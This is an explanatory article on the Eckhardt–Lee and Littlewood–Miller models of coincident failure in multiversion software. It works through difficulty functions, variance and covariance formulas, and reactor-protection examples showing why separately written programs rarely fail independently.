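# The Eckhardt–Lee and Littlewood–Miller models of coincident failure

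## Why several versions are built, and what independence was assumed to mean

The Eckhardt–Lee and Littlewood–Miller models are probability models from software reliability engineering. They concern systems in which several programs, each written by a different team, do the same job, so that a mistake in one need not bring down the whole system. Much of the earlier writing on such systems assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985), a NASA technical memorandum, that the programs will usually fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because some inputs are harder than others for every team. Littlewood and Miller generalised the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods, and found that joint failures can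 then be rarer than they would be under independence.

That expectation came from hardware, where engineers had long relied on duplication. When one component wears out, another takes over, and because components wear separately, both seldom fail at once. Copying a program does not protect against a mistake in it, because the copy contains the same mistake and will fail on the same input. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, concludes that each program in a redundant set has to be developed separately.

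He and Liming Chen, at the University of California, Los Angeles, had turned this into a procedure. The work began in 1975 as "redundant programming" and was renamed N-version programming within two years. Two or more teams each write a program to the same specification, without interacting. The programs run side by side, and a decision algorithm compares their outputs and looks for a consensus. Where practical, the teams also use different algorithms, languages and tools. An earlier form of the idea appeared in 1834, in Dionysius Lardner's article on Babbage's calculating engine. Lardner recommended giving the same calculation to "separate and independent computers" (then people) and thought the check stronger still if they used different methods.

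In 1977 Chen and Avizienis based the procedure on what they called a fundamental conjecture, that independent programming efforts "will greatly reduce the probability of identical software faults" in two or more versions. Faults here are mistakes in the code, and Chen and Avizienis did not estimate the size of the reduction. Engineers still adopted the approach for railway interlocking, Airbus flight controls and reactor protection, among other applications listed in Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995).

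### How a deterministic program comes to have a failure probability

A reactor protection system must shut the reactor down when the plant enters a dangerous state. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a design with two channels. Each channel has its own sensors, computer and actuators, does not communicate with the other, and can shut the reactor down whatever the other does. Suppose the two computers run different *versions*, which are programs that separate teams write to the same specification. This is a *1-out-of-2 system*, which needs only one version to succeed and so fails only if both fail. A *2-out-of-3 system* has three versions and follows the majority, so two failures are enough to defeat it.

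A *demand* is one complete situation that the system must handle. For the reactor, it is the full series of temperature, pressure and flow-rate readings that the sensors take during an event. The whole series is needed because the program's response to each set of readings also depends on values it stored earlier. Older papers call a demand an "input".

If a program fails on a demand once, it will fail on that demand every time until somebody removes the fault. We can still give the program a probability of failure because nobody knows which emergency will come next, or exactly how it will unfold, and so nobody knows whether the program will mishandle it. The *demand profile*, Q(x), gives the probability that each demand x arises in use. A version's *probability of failure on demand*, or pfd, is the chance that it fails on a demand drawn from that profile. The pfd therefore depends on the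 setting as well as the program, so the same code has a different pfd in a plant with a different mix of emergencies.

The *score function* v(x) of a version equals 1 where the version fails on demand x and 0 where it succeeds. The score function is fixed once the program is written. To keep the arithmetic easy, the example uses an invented plant with four possible demands and unrealistically high failure rates.

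| Demand | Q(x) | Score of version A | Score of version B | Score of version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow overheating | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden loss of coolant flow | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of flow with a faulty sensor | 0.03 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Break in a steam pipe | 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The *expectation* of a quantity is its average over all possibilities, each weighted by its probability. Version B scores 1 on two demands, with probabilities 0.03 and 0.02, and 0 on all others, so the expectation of its score is 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05, which is also its pfd. Any version's pfd is the expectation of its score function, the sum of v(x)Q(x) over all demands. Version A also has a pfd of 0.05, and version C has a pfd of 0.03.

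Nobody could draw up such a table for a real plant, because there are far too many demands to list. Engineers can instead estimate the pfd by testing on demands like those in actual use, but a lower pfd takes much more testing to demonstrate. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that to be 99% confident that a pfd is no worse than 0.001, an assessor must see about 4,600 consecutive demands without a failure, and for 0.0001 about 46,000. Real systems have targets in this range. For example, the software-based protection system of the Sizewell B reactor in Britain had a required pfd of 0.0001, and the regulator later accepted 0.001. By the same calculation, a pfd of 0.000001 would take about 4.6 million failure-free demands.

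### What independent failures would give

Using two versions seems to avoid this problem. If each channel of the shutdown system has a pfd of 0.001 and their failures are statistically independent, the chance that both fail on the next demand is 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001. Two tests of 4,600 demands would then support roughly the same claim as one test of 4.6 million. With three versions and a majority vote, the gain is nearly as large. If each version has a pfd of p, the system fails with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, where the first term is for exactly two failures and the second is for all three. For p = 0.001, this is about 0.000003.

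But the multiplication is valid only if one version fails on one in a thousand of the demands on which the other fails, the same rate at which it fails on demands in general. If it instead fails on one in ten of them, the system's pfd is 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, which is ten times better than a single version but a hundred times worse than the 0.000001 that multiplying the two pfds gives.

The case for building several versions depends on whether developing them separately makes their failures independent. People confused this question by using the word "independent" for teams that do not communicate, for a statistical assumption about how versions are produced, and for the behaviour of the finished programs.

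*Isolated teams* are kept apart by organisational rules. Avizienis describes rules against what he calls "fault leaks", the routes by which one mistake can reach two versions, such as casual conversation, email between teams, a flaw in shared training or manuals, or a faulty compiler that everyone uses. The programming teams are not allowed to communicate directly. They send written questions to a coordinating team, which replies to the team that asked or to all of them, and keeps the correspondence in case a leak needs to be traced. However, according to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important defence against errors in the requirements.

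*Independent selection* is the statistical assumption. Nobody can predict which program a team will produce, so Eckhardt and Lee treat each version as a random draw from the population of programs that programmers might write to the specification. Selection is independent when one draw has no bearing on another. Someone who already knew that population could not guess the second team's program any better after learning every demand on which the first team's version fails. Isolating the teams is the practical way to approximate this, because a programmer who passed on a misreading of the specification to another team would make the draws dependent. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that even advocates of diverse software might regard such strong separateness as an unattainable ideal.

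The multiplication is valid only if the versions have *independent failures*. For a given pair of versions, this means that the probability of meeting a demand on which both fail equals the product of their pfds. Eckhardt and Lee stress that "independent" in their model refers only to how versions are selected, and they prove that independent selection does not in general produce independent failures.

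Bishop distinguishes the claim that separate teams will make different mistakes from the "much stronger assumption" that the versions' failure probabilities multiply. Readers understandably confused the two. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, quote a 1985 paper by Avizienis that moves from the first to the second in one sentence, hypothesising that because the versions are written independently, "errors in their results are uncorrelated". The 1977 conjecture had made a weaker claim than this.

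Knight and Leveson object that an experimenter can't test the weaker claim, because nobody has said how low a "low probability" must be. Statistical independence is well defined, and some practitioners did assume it. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) had earlier described the method's gain in reliability as depending on that assumption, which the two tested on 27 programs and rejected. Their argument for testing the stronger claim seems right, but the choice limits what a negative result can show. Two versions might fall well short of independence and still fail together far less often than either fails alone, as in the one-in-ten case above, and that result would be consistent with the 1977 conjecture.

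### Coincident failures and how to measure them

Another gap between the conjecture and the multiplication is that the conjecture concerns identical faults, whereas a redundant system fails when its versions fail together. A *coincident failure* is the failure of two or more versions on the same demand, whether or not their wrong outputs are identical. If both shutdown channels fail to respond to a loss of coolant, the reactor keeps running, even if one program mishandled a sensor reading and the other a timer. Knight and Leveson found that many of the faults behind coincident failures in their programs looked unrelated, and some were in quite different parts of the code.

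Mark Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, did not accept so broad a definition for systems that vote. He argued that such a system gives a wrong result only when the coinciding errors are similar, since dissimilar errors cannot form a false majority. Knight and Leveson answered that a system which produces no output when it should has also failed. If producing no output were acceptable, one could make any program perfectly reliable by having it abort every time. Eckhardt and Lee take the same view for critical functions such as flight control, where they assume that there is no safe state to enter and no higher authority able to take over. Joseph's distinction has more force where a safe state does exist, because a detected disagreement can then lead to a safe action.

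*Covariance* measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. It is the expectation of their product minus the product of their expectations. For two score functions the product equals 1 only on demands where both versions fail, so its expectation is the probability of a coincident failure, and therefore

probability that both fail = (pfd of one) × (pfd of the other) + covariance of their scores.

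In the invented plant, versions B and C both fail on a loss of flow with a faulty sensor, which has probability 0.03. The product of their pfds is 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015, so their covariance is 0.03 − 0.0015 = 0.0285, and they fail together twenty times as often as they would if they were independent. Versions A and B never fail together, so their covariance is 0 − 0.0025 = −0.0025, and they are a better pair than an independent one. Two particular programs fail independently only if their covariance is exactly zero, which requires the probability that both fail to equal the product of their pfds.

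*Variance* is the average squared distance of a quantity from its expectation, which equals the expectation of the square minus the square of the expectation. Eckhardt and Lee give an example with two similar coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. The probability of tails therefore has expectation 0.5, and since it always lies 0.1 away from that, its variance is 0.01. Suppose a condition is chosen at random and both coins are tossed under it. Neither coin affects the other, yet the probability that both land tails is 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26. This exceeds the 0.25 that independence would give by 0.01, which is the variance.

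## The Eckhardt–Lee model of varying difficulty

The two coins are a simple version of the model that Eckhardt and Lee built for software. The coins correspond to two programs, the condition of the toss to the demand, and tails to a failure. Like the coins, the programs don't influence each other, but both have to handle the same demand. If some demands are more likely than others to make a program fail, two programs, even from teams that never met, will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

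Other researchers had already doubted that failures were independent, and an earlier model used a single correlation factor to account for dependence. Eckhardt and Lee questioned whether one number was enough, because the chance of a shared failure probably differs from demand to demand. They instead used a function that assigns a value to each demand.

### Two random draws

The model has two sources of randomness. The first is the draw of a version from the population of possible programs. Eckhardt and Lee suggest picturing this population as either the real programmers who could write to the specification or the results of running the same development project many times. Salako (2012), in *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software*, defines it more concretely. Since any program must fit in a computer's memory, the population can be every string of L zeros and ones,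 where L is the number of bits the memory holds. Most of these strings have probability zero because no team would write them. Each remaining program π has a probability P(π), which depends on the specification, the people, their methods and tests, and their schedule and budget. Littlewood and colleagues admit that this is an unusual idea and that nobody could list the programs or their probabilities, but the derivation does not require knowing them.

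The demand is also random, and demand x occurs with probability Q(x) regardless of which program is running. The program and the demand together determine whether the program fails.

Now hold the demand fixed and let only the program vary. The *difficulty function* θ(x) is the probability that a version drawn at random from the development process fails on demand x. To calculate it, add up the probabilities of all the programs that fail on x:

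θ(x) = sum over all programs π of P(π) × v(π, x),

where v(π, x) is the score of program π on demand x. If a thousand separate teams wrote programs to the specification and about 700 of the programs failed on x, then θ(x) would be about 0.7.

Eckhardt and Lee call this function the intensity of coincident errors. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, introduced the name "difficulty function" and extended the model to versions with different difficulty functions.

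The difficulty θ(x) covers failures from any cause. Sometimes the cause is a hard intellectual problem. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of an aircraft under computer control, where programmers are more likely to make mistakes about a landing in severe wind shear than about level flight in perfect weather. Salako mentions other causes, including ambiguous specifications, development tools that make certain mistakes more likely, and debugging that covers too little. An intellectually easy demand can therefore have a high θ(x) if, say, the specification describes it badly. Difficulty depends on the development process as well as the demand, so a company that changes its process changes θ.

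### From one demand to all demands

The pfd of a single version depends on which program the team happens to write, so before the work begins we can give only its average over the possible programs. That average equals E[θ], the expectation of θ(x) over the demand profile, because both are the sum of P(π) × Q(x) over every combination of a program π and a demand x on which it fails. We can add over demands first, which gives each program's pfd, and then average over programs, or add over programs first, which gives each demand's difficulty, and then average over demands.

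Next, let two isolated teams each write a version, and keep the demand fixed at x. Because the teams' selections are independent, the probability that one writes π and the other writes ρ is P(π) × P(ρ). Both versions fail on x only if both scores are 1, so

probability that both fail on x = sum over all pairs of P(π) × P(ρ) × v(π, x) × v(ρ, x) = θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)².

The double sum factors into two identical sums, each equal to θ(x). If 70% of possible programs fail on a demand, both members of a pair fail on it with probability 0.49. The versions' failures are independent once the demand is fixed, a property called *conditional independence*. Someone who knows the demand x and the value of θ(x) learns nothing about the second version from seeing the first one fail.

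The step relies on multiplying P(π) by P(ρ), and Salako gives a way to check when that is justified. If the teams are perfectly isolated, an observer inside one team's project could not tell from anything that happens there whether a second team exists. If the teams instead shared a set of tests, both projects' histories would have to include those tests. Some combinations of histories would then be impossible, and the probabilities could no longer simply be multiplied.

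Finally, let the demand vary as well. The probability that both versions fail on a randomly arising demand is the average of θ(x)² over the demand profile, written E[θ²]. Multiplying the two average pfds would give (E[θ])² instead. To compare these two quantities, write m for E[θ] and expand the definition of the variance:

Var(θ) = E[(θ − m)²] = E[θ²] − 2m·E[θ] + m² = E[θ²] − m².

Moving m² to the other side gives the main result of the model:

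probability that both fail = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The term (E[θ])² is the probability that independence would give. The variance is an average of squares and cannot be negative, so the true probability is never smaller than (E[θ])².

For two particular programs, the corresponding extra term was the covariance of their scores, which was negative for versions A and B in the invented plant. The variance of θ is the average of that covariance over all the pairs that two teams might write. This average cannot be negative, although the covariance for some pairs may be.

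### An example with five demands

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the formula with five possible demands and four possible programs. The number in brackets after each program is the probability that a team writes it, and a 1 marks a failure.

| Demand | Q(x) | Program 1 (0.1) | Program 2 (0.2) | Program 3 (0.4) | Program 4 (0.3) | θ(x) | θ(x)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
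| x2 | 0.001 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| x3 | 0.004 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| x4 | 0.0045 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| x5 | 0.0005 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

On demand x4, for example, programs 1, 2 and 3 fail, so θ(x4) = 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7. Weighting each θ(x) by Q(x) gives the average pfd of a single version:

E[θ] = 0.0001 + 0.0024 + 0.00315 + 0.00015 = 0.0058.

Weighting each θ(x)² in the same way gives the probability that both channels of a 1-out-of-2 system fail:

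E[θ²] = 0.00001 + 0.00144 + 0.002205 + 0.000045 = 0.0037.

If the two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail would be 0.0058² = 0.0000336. An engineer who multiplied the pfds would expect the second version to reduce the probability of system failure by a factor of 172, but it reduces it by only about a third. The *coincident-failure ratio* is the joint failure probability divided by the product of the separate ones. It is 1 under independence and about 110 in this example.

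Nearly all of the 0.0037 comes from x3 and x4. Together they make up less than 1% of demands, but most programs fail on them. Programs 2 and 3 fail on exactly the same demands. Each team writes one of the two with probability 0.6, so both teams do in 36% of pairs. In another 10%, both teams write program 1 or both write program 4, so 46% of pairs have two channels with identical failures. Another 42% of pairs combine program 4 with one of the others and never fail together. The figure of 0.0037 is an average over all pairs, and a particular pair may be much better or much worse.

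### One failure as evidence about the demand

Programs written without any contact are dependent overall, even though they are independent on every single demand. This is because an observer usually doesn't know which demand has arisen, and a failure is evidence about which one it was.

Before either version in the example runs, there is a 99% chance that the demand is x1, on which no program fails. If the first version fails, the demand cannot be x1. The probability of each other demand is then θ(x) × Q(x) divided by E[θ], which is its share of all the failures of a single version. This is about 54% for x4, 41% for x3, 3% for x5 and 2% for x2. The first version's failure is therefore good reason to think that the demand is difficult.

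To find the chance that the second version fails too, average θ(x) using these new probabilities. The result in general is

probability that the second fails, given that the first has failed = E[θ²] / E[θ] = E[θ] + Var(θ) / E[θ].

In the example, the probability that the second version fails given that the first has failed is 0.0037 / 0.0058, or about 64%, compared with about 0.6% when nothing is known about the first. With the coins, one tails raises the chance of a second only from 50% to 52%, because the two conditions differ so little.

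The first failure does not cause the second. Salako draws the model as a network whose arrows show influence. Each version has an arrow to its own failure, and the demand has an arrow to each failure, so only the demand connects the two. If an operator could identify the demand as x4 in advance, the second version's chance of failure would be 0.7 whether or not the first had failed. The failures are dependent only when the demand is unknown, which is the case that matters for predicting how a system will perform in use.

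Littlewood and Miller proved more generally that, for any level of difficulty, learning that a version has failed on a demand never lowers the probability that the demand's difficulty exceeds that level. In the example, a failure raises the probability that θ(x) exceeds 0.5 from 0.85% to about 96%.

### What independence would require

The formula gives independence only when Var(θ) = 0. Eckhardt and Lee prove for any number of versions that *failures are independent if and only if θ(x) is constant, except possibly on a set of demands that has probability zero*. Demands in that set add nothing to any of the averages.

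For two versions, the "if" part holds because when θ(x) equals m everywhere, E[θ²] is m², the product of the average pfds. The "only if" part holds because independence requires E[θ²] = m², which makes the variance of θ zero, so θ cannot vary.

A constant θ would be strange for real programs. For independence to hold in the example with the same average pfd, 0.58% of possible programs would have to fail on x1, the routine demand that makes up 99% of use, and the same percentage would have to fail on x4. Wind shear would then be no harder to program for than level flight. Eckhardt and Lee point out that independence fails even in an ordinary situation, where no version fails on most demands and a small percentage of versions fail on a small portion of them. They add that anyone who multiplies pfds implicitly assumes a constant θ, because replacing θ(x) with the average difficulty turns their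 formula into the independence formula.

Littlewood and colleagues think constant difficulty is so unlikely in real problems that one can always expect positive correlation between versions. This seems a fair judgement about programs, though the theorem doesn't determine how strong the correlation is. Someone who defends multiplying the failure probabilities could accept that θ varies and still hope that it varies too little to matter. The variation is that small for the coins, where an engineer could safely ignore the difference between 0.26 and 0.25. Data are needed to tell whether a real population of programs is more like the coins or the five-demand example.

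### Why low difficulty does not mean independence

The variance of θ determines how far the joint probability of failure departs from the product of the individual probabilities. Eckhardt and Lee therefore warn that failures may not be close to independent even if every demand is easy, so that only a few programs fail on any given one. High difficulty does not imply dependence either.

Eckhardt and Lee use an invented distribution of difficulties to illustrate what they think a reasonable population of programs might look like. On 98.98% of demands, every program succeeds. On the rest, the difficulty runs from 0.01 to 0.10, so at most one program in ten fails on any demand. Harder demands are rarer, with probabilities falling from 0.00512 at a difficulty of 0.01 to 0.00001 at a difficulty of 0.10. The average pfd is about 0.0002.

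Although these look like good programs, the variance formula implies that a pair of them will fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The table compares them with the earlier examples and with a population in which every demand has a difficulty of 0.1.

| Population | Average pfd | Probability that both fail | Value under independence | Coincident-failure ratio | Chance of second failure after the first |
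|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant difficulty of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 10% |
| Two coins | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 1.04 | 52% |
| Five demands | 0.0058 | 0.0037 | 0.0000336 | 110 | 64% |
| Eckhardt and Lee's invented distribution | 0.0002 | 0.000006 | 0.00000004 | 145 | 3% |

The programs with a constant difficulty of 0.1 are far worse than those in Eckhardt and Lee's distribution, yet their failures are exactly independent. Dividing the main formula by (E[θ])² shows why:

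coincident-failure ratio = 1 + Var(θ) / (E[θ])².

The ratio depends on the size of the variance relative to the square of the average. The coins have a larger variance than either of the software examples, but their average is so high that the variance barely affects the ratio. In a population of reliable programs the average is tiny, so even a small variance can be many times the square of the average.

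If a better process cut the difficulty of every demand to a tenth, the variance and the square of the average would each fall by a factor of 100, so their ratio would not change. The average pfd would also fall to a tenth, but multiplying the pfds of two programs would still underestimate their probability of failing together by the same factor as before.

A second version can still be useful when the ratio is high. In Eckhardt and Lee's distribution, a pair fails about 34 times less often than a single version, because the second version succeeds on 97% of the demands on which the first fails. The pair in the five-demand example has a lower ratio but fails only 1.6 times less often than a single version.

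The ratio can rise even as the system becomes safer. Suppose that better testing removed every failure on x4, the most difficult of the five demands. The probability of joint failure would fall from 0.0037 to about 0.0015, but the ratio would rise from 110 to about 213, because the square of the average pfd would fall by a larger proportion. The ratio measures how much the multiplication underestimates the probability of joint failure, so E[θ²] itself is the better measure of how safe the system is.

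### Hughes's model for hardware

R. P. Hughes published a very similar model for pumps, valves and other physical components in 1987. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini call the two models essentially identical and say Hughes developed his independently (*A note on reliability estimation of functionally diverse systems*, 1999).

Hardware engineers already knew that components in a redundant system sometimes fail together, and they commonly allowed for this with a *β-factor*, the probability that when one channel fails, the others also fail from a common cause. Littlewood cites a 1981 study by Bourne, Edwards and others, who had some data for values between 0.07 and 0.4. They considered a 2-out-of-3 system that had to achieve a failure probability below 0.001. If failures were independent, a failure probability of 0.018 for each component would be low enough. When they allowed realistically for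 common causes, it had to be below 0.005.

A β-factor is a single number, much like the correlation factor that Eckhardt and Lee rejected for software. Littlewood asked whether the factor would stay the same as components improved. If better engineering mostly removed faults peculiar to one channel, common failures would make up a growing share of the remaining failures. He found little hard evidence either way.

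Hughes (1988), in *A Framework for Dependent Failure Analysis*, instead let a component's failure probability vary with its "environment", which includes temperature and similar conditions but also the quality of maintenance and manufacture. Environments correspond to demands in the Eckhardt–Lee model. Components of the same type fail independently within one environment, but their failures are dependent when the environment varies, because they share the conditions that make failure more likely.

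Littlewood explains this with an emergency cooling system that has two similar pumps and works if at least one of them starts. If one pump fails to start, the other is more likely than usual to fail as well, because the first failure suggests that conditions are stressful for all pumps of this type. If failures were independent, the second pump would still fail with its usual probability p.

How much more likely depends on how the failure probability varies between environments. Littlewood compares two extremes, in both of which a pump fails 10% of the time on average:

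- If every environment gives each pump a failure probability of 0.1, the failures are independent and both pumps fail with probability 0.01.
- If all pumps fail in 10% of environments and none fail in the others, both pumps fail with probability 0.1. The second pump adds nothing.

Real systems should lie somewhere in between. For instance, if each pump fails half the time in a fifth of environments and never fails elsewhere, the average failure probability is again 0.1, but both pumps fail with probability 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.05. The probability of system failure cannot exceed p, because the square of a probability is never larger than the probability. Likewise, for software, E[θ²] cannot exceed E[θ] however much the difficulty varies, so a 1-out-of-2 system is on average at least as reliable as a single version.

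The mathematics is the same for pumps and programs, but the probabilities have different meanings. Two pumps of one type share a design and differ only in small, hidden physical ways, whereas two program versions have different designs. A pump may also start today and fail to start tomorrow in the same environment, while a program that fails on a demand will always fail on it. Someone who knew how every program behaves on every demand could predict each result with certainty, but no amount of similar knowledge would make this possible for pumps.

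Littlewood therefore generalises Hughes's model by giving each component its own probability of failure in each environment. Hughes's failure probability is then an average over components, and programs are the special case in which every individual probability is 0 or 1.

This general form also lets us swap the roles of component and environment, so that one component meets two environments in turn, rather than two components meeting one environment. If the component fails in the first environment, it is probably weak and so more likely to fail in the second. For hardware, this makes sense only if a repair can restore the component to its earlier state.

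The same reasoning applies to software whose faults nobody has fixed. In the five-demand example, the four programs have pfds of 0.0055, 0.0085, 0.0085 and 0.0005. A program that has failed on one demand has about a 0.8% chance of failing on the next, separately drawn demand, up from 0.58%. This rise is much smaller than the jump to 64% for a second program on the same demand, so a failure here is much stronger evidence that the demand is difficult than that the program is unreliable.

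The two models also differ in the data that engineers can collect. Engineers may have records from many similar hardware components in a fairly small number of environments. They can test software on a very large number of demands, but a real project usually has only the two or three versions that go into the system. That is far too few to estimate θ(x), a proportion of all the programs that teams might have written.

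## The Littlewood–Miller model and when failures become negatively correlated

The variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula arises because both teams draw their programs from the same population with the same probabilities. A demand that is hard for one team is then equally hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption and let each team work in its own way, so two versions can fail together less often than independent versions would. They also found a symmetry in the older model, a "precise duality between input choice and program choice", which helps explain where the dependence comes from.

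### Programs and demands can exchange roles

In the table for the five-demand example, averaging along a row gives a demand's difficulty θ(x), and averaging down a column gives a program's pfd, which we can write as

φ(π) = sum over all demands x of Q(x) × v(π, x).

The two averages have the same form, with P and Q exchanged. Any result about two programs that meet one demand therefore has a counterpart about one program that meets two demands. Suppose that a team writes a program, nobody corrects it, and two demands arise independently. A given program π fails on both with probability φ(π)². Averaging over all the programs that the team might have written gives

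probability that one program fails on both demands = E[φ²] = (E[φ])² + Var(φ).

This is Eckhardt and Lee's formula with the expectation taken over programs instead of demands. E[φ] and E[θ] are both the average pfd of a single version, so the two formulas differ only in the variance term. In the five-demand example, the variance of θ is about 0.0037 and the variance of φ is only about 0.000013, so sharing a demand creates far more dependence there than sharing a program.

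In both cases the two trials are dependent because they share something that varies, either the demand or the program. The two channels of a protection system must respond to the same emergency, so a designer cannot remove the shared demand. But the designer can make the two programs come from different distributions.

### A difficulty function for each methodology

In the Eckhardt–Lee model, versions differ only because separate people happen to make different choices, which is called *natural diversity*. Under *forced diversity*, project managers require the teams to work differently. Littlewood and colleagues mention different programming languages and testing regimes, and give the Airbus A320's flight control software as an industrial example.

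A *methodology* is the set of constraints on how a team develops a version. For Salako, these constraints include the team's members, tools, algorithms and ways of checking the program, so a methodology covers more than the choice of language. Littlewood and Miller describe a methodology as a sequence of decisions and show that different decisions are likely to produce versions that behave differently.

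In the model, each methodology is a probability distribution over the same set of possible programs. A program that is common under methodology A may be rare or impossible under methodology B. If P_A(π) and P_B(π) are the probabilities of program π under the two methodologies, each has its own difficulty function:

θA(x) = sum over all programs π of P_A(π) × v(π, x),

θB(x) = sum over all programs π of P_B(π) × v(π, x).

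Now let one isolated team use A and another use B, and keep the demand fixed at x. The first team writes π and the second writes ρ with probability P_A(π) × P_B(ρ). The double sum factors as it did before, but into two different parts:

probability that both fail on x = θA(x) × θB(x).

The versions are still conditionally independent once the demand is fixed. Averaging over the demand profile gives E[θAθB]. Since a covariance is the expectation of a product minus the product of the expectations, the main formula of the model follows at once:

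probability that both fail = E[θAθB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

If the two difficulty functions are identical, the covariance becomes the variance of θ, which cannot be negative, and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. If the functions differ, the covariance can be negative.

In an extreme case of the five-demand example, methodology A never leads to program 4 and methodology B always does. Program 4 fails only on demand x5, where the other three programs succeed. At least one of θA(x) and θB(x) is therefore zero for every demand, so the two versions never fail together, even though every version that either team could write contains a fault.

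Negative correlation can reduce the probability of joint failure no further than zero. When the programs are reliable, it can therefore change the independent value much less than positive correlation can. If both methodologies have an average pfd of 0.001, the probability of joint failure can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.001, and independence puts it at 0.000001. Negative correlation can lower the independent value by at most 0.000001, whereas positive correlation can raise it by almost 0.001.

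### What must happen on the demands where one version fails

Suppose that the version from methodology A has failed. The probability of each demand is now its share of A's failures, θA(x) × Q(x) / E[θA]. Averaging θB(x) with these new probabilities gives the chance that the version from B fails as well:

probability that B fails, given that A has failed = E[θAθB] / E[θA] = E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB) / E[θA].

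The covariance is therefore negative exactly when

sum over all demands x of θB(x) × [θA(x) × Q(x) / E[θA]] < E[θB].

For failures to be negatively correlated, B must fail less often than its own average on the demands where A tends to fail. The condition stays the same if A and B are swapped, because multiplying both sides by E[θA] gives E[θAθB] < E[θA] × E[θB].

Littlewood and colleagues put the idea informally as "what you find difficult, I may find easy (or at least easier)". For the correlation to be negative, methodology B must do better on the demands that A finds difficult than B does overall. Doing better than A on those demands is not enough. If B's difficulty were a tenth of A's on every demand, B would be much the better methodology, yet the covariance would be positive, at a tenth of the variance of θA.

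Negative correlation could arise in a protection system that meets fast and slow emergencies equally often. Versions from methodology A might handle slow emergencies well and fast ones less well, while versions from methodology B do the reverse.

| Demand class | Probability | θA | θB | θA × θB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast emergencies | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Slow emergencies | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
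| Average over both | | 0.0055 | 0.0055 | 0.00001 |

Under independence, both versions would fail with probability 0.0055² = 0.00003025. The actual probability is 0.00001, so the covariance is −0.00002025 and the coincident-failure ratio is 0.33. If A's version fails, there is a 91% chance that the emergency is fast, and B's version usually handles fast emergencies well. The chance that B's version fails therefore drops from 0.55% to 0.18%.

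Two versions from the same methodology would both fail with probability 0.5 × 0.01² + 0.5 × 0.001² = 0.0000505. This is about five times the probability for the mixed pair, although all the versions have the same average pfd.

### When the covariance is zero or positive

If θB has the same value b on every demand, then E[θAθB] = b × E[θA] and the covariance is zero, however much θA varies. A failure of A's version is still evidence about which demand has arisen, but B's version is equally likely to fail on every demand, so this evidence doesn't change its probability of failure. The covariance is also zero if θA is constant and θB varies.

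The converse does not hold. In the Eckhardt–Lee model, independence requires a constant difficulty, but here both functions can vary and still have zero covariance if their positive and negative contributions cancel. To see what these contributions are, draw two demands X and Y independently from the demand profile. Multiplying out the brackets shows that

E[(θA(X) − θA(Y)) × (θB(X) − θB(Y))] = 2E[θAθB] − 2E[θA] × E[θB] = 2 × Cov(θA, θB).

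For a pair of demands, the product inside the expectation is positive when the same demand is harder for both methodologies, and negative when one demand is harder for A and the other for B. The covariance is negative only if pairs of the second kind outweigh pairs of the first, taking into account how often each kind occurs and how large the differences in difficulty are.

Suppose a single hardness variable determines both difficulties, and neither θA nor θB ever falls as hardness rises. Then no two demands can have opposite orders of difficulty under the two methodologies, so the covariance is at least zero. It is zero only if at least one of the difficulty functions is constant. For example, if a landing in severe wind shear is harder to program than level flight in any language, changing the language may reduce mistakes on both, but it cannot make the covariance over these two demands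 negative.

Shared hardness of this kind is a good reason to expect positive correlation in practice. Littlewood and colleagues also consider positive correlation likely, even between versions from different methodologies, and Littlewood thinks negatively correlated failures may be very rare. It therefore seems that a designer should look for methodologies with opposite strengths, but even these may not make the covariance negative.

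### The effect of routine demands

In the last example, every demand on the protection system was an emergency that its versions might mishandle. Many systems mostly receive demands that almost any program handles correctly. Suppose that the methodologies are unchanged, but that the fast and slow emergencies together make up only 1% of demands, still in equal numbers, and that neither methodology ever produces a version that fails on the other 99%.

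| | Emergencies are all demands | Emergencies are 1% of demands |
|---|---|---|
| Average pfd of each version | 0.0055 | 0.000055 |
| Probability that both versions fail | 0.00001 | 0.0000001 |
| Value under independence | 0.00003025 | 0.000000003 |
| Coincident-failure ratio | 0.33 | 33 |
| Chance that B fails after A has failed | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Probability that two versions from A both fail | 0.0000505 | 0.0000005 |

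The correlation is now positive, even though the two methodologies still have exactly opposite weaknesses. Multiplying the two pfds would underestimate the probability of joint failure by a factor of 33.

The chance that B fails after A has failed is the same in both columns, because A's version can only fail in an emergency. B's average pfd, however, has fallen from 0.55% to 0.0055%. Learning that A has failed used to lower the estimated chance that B would fail too, but now raises it, because it rules out the routine demands, on which B cannot fail.

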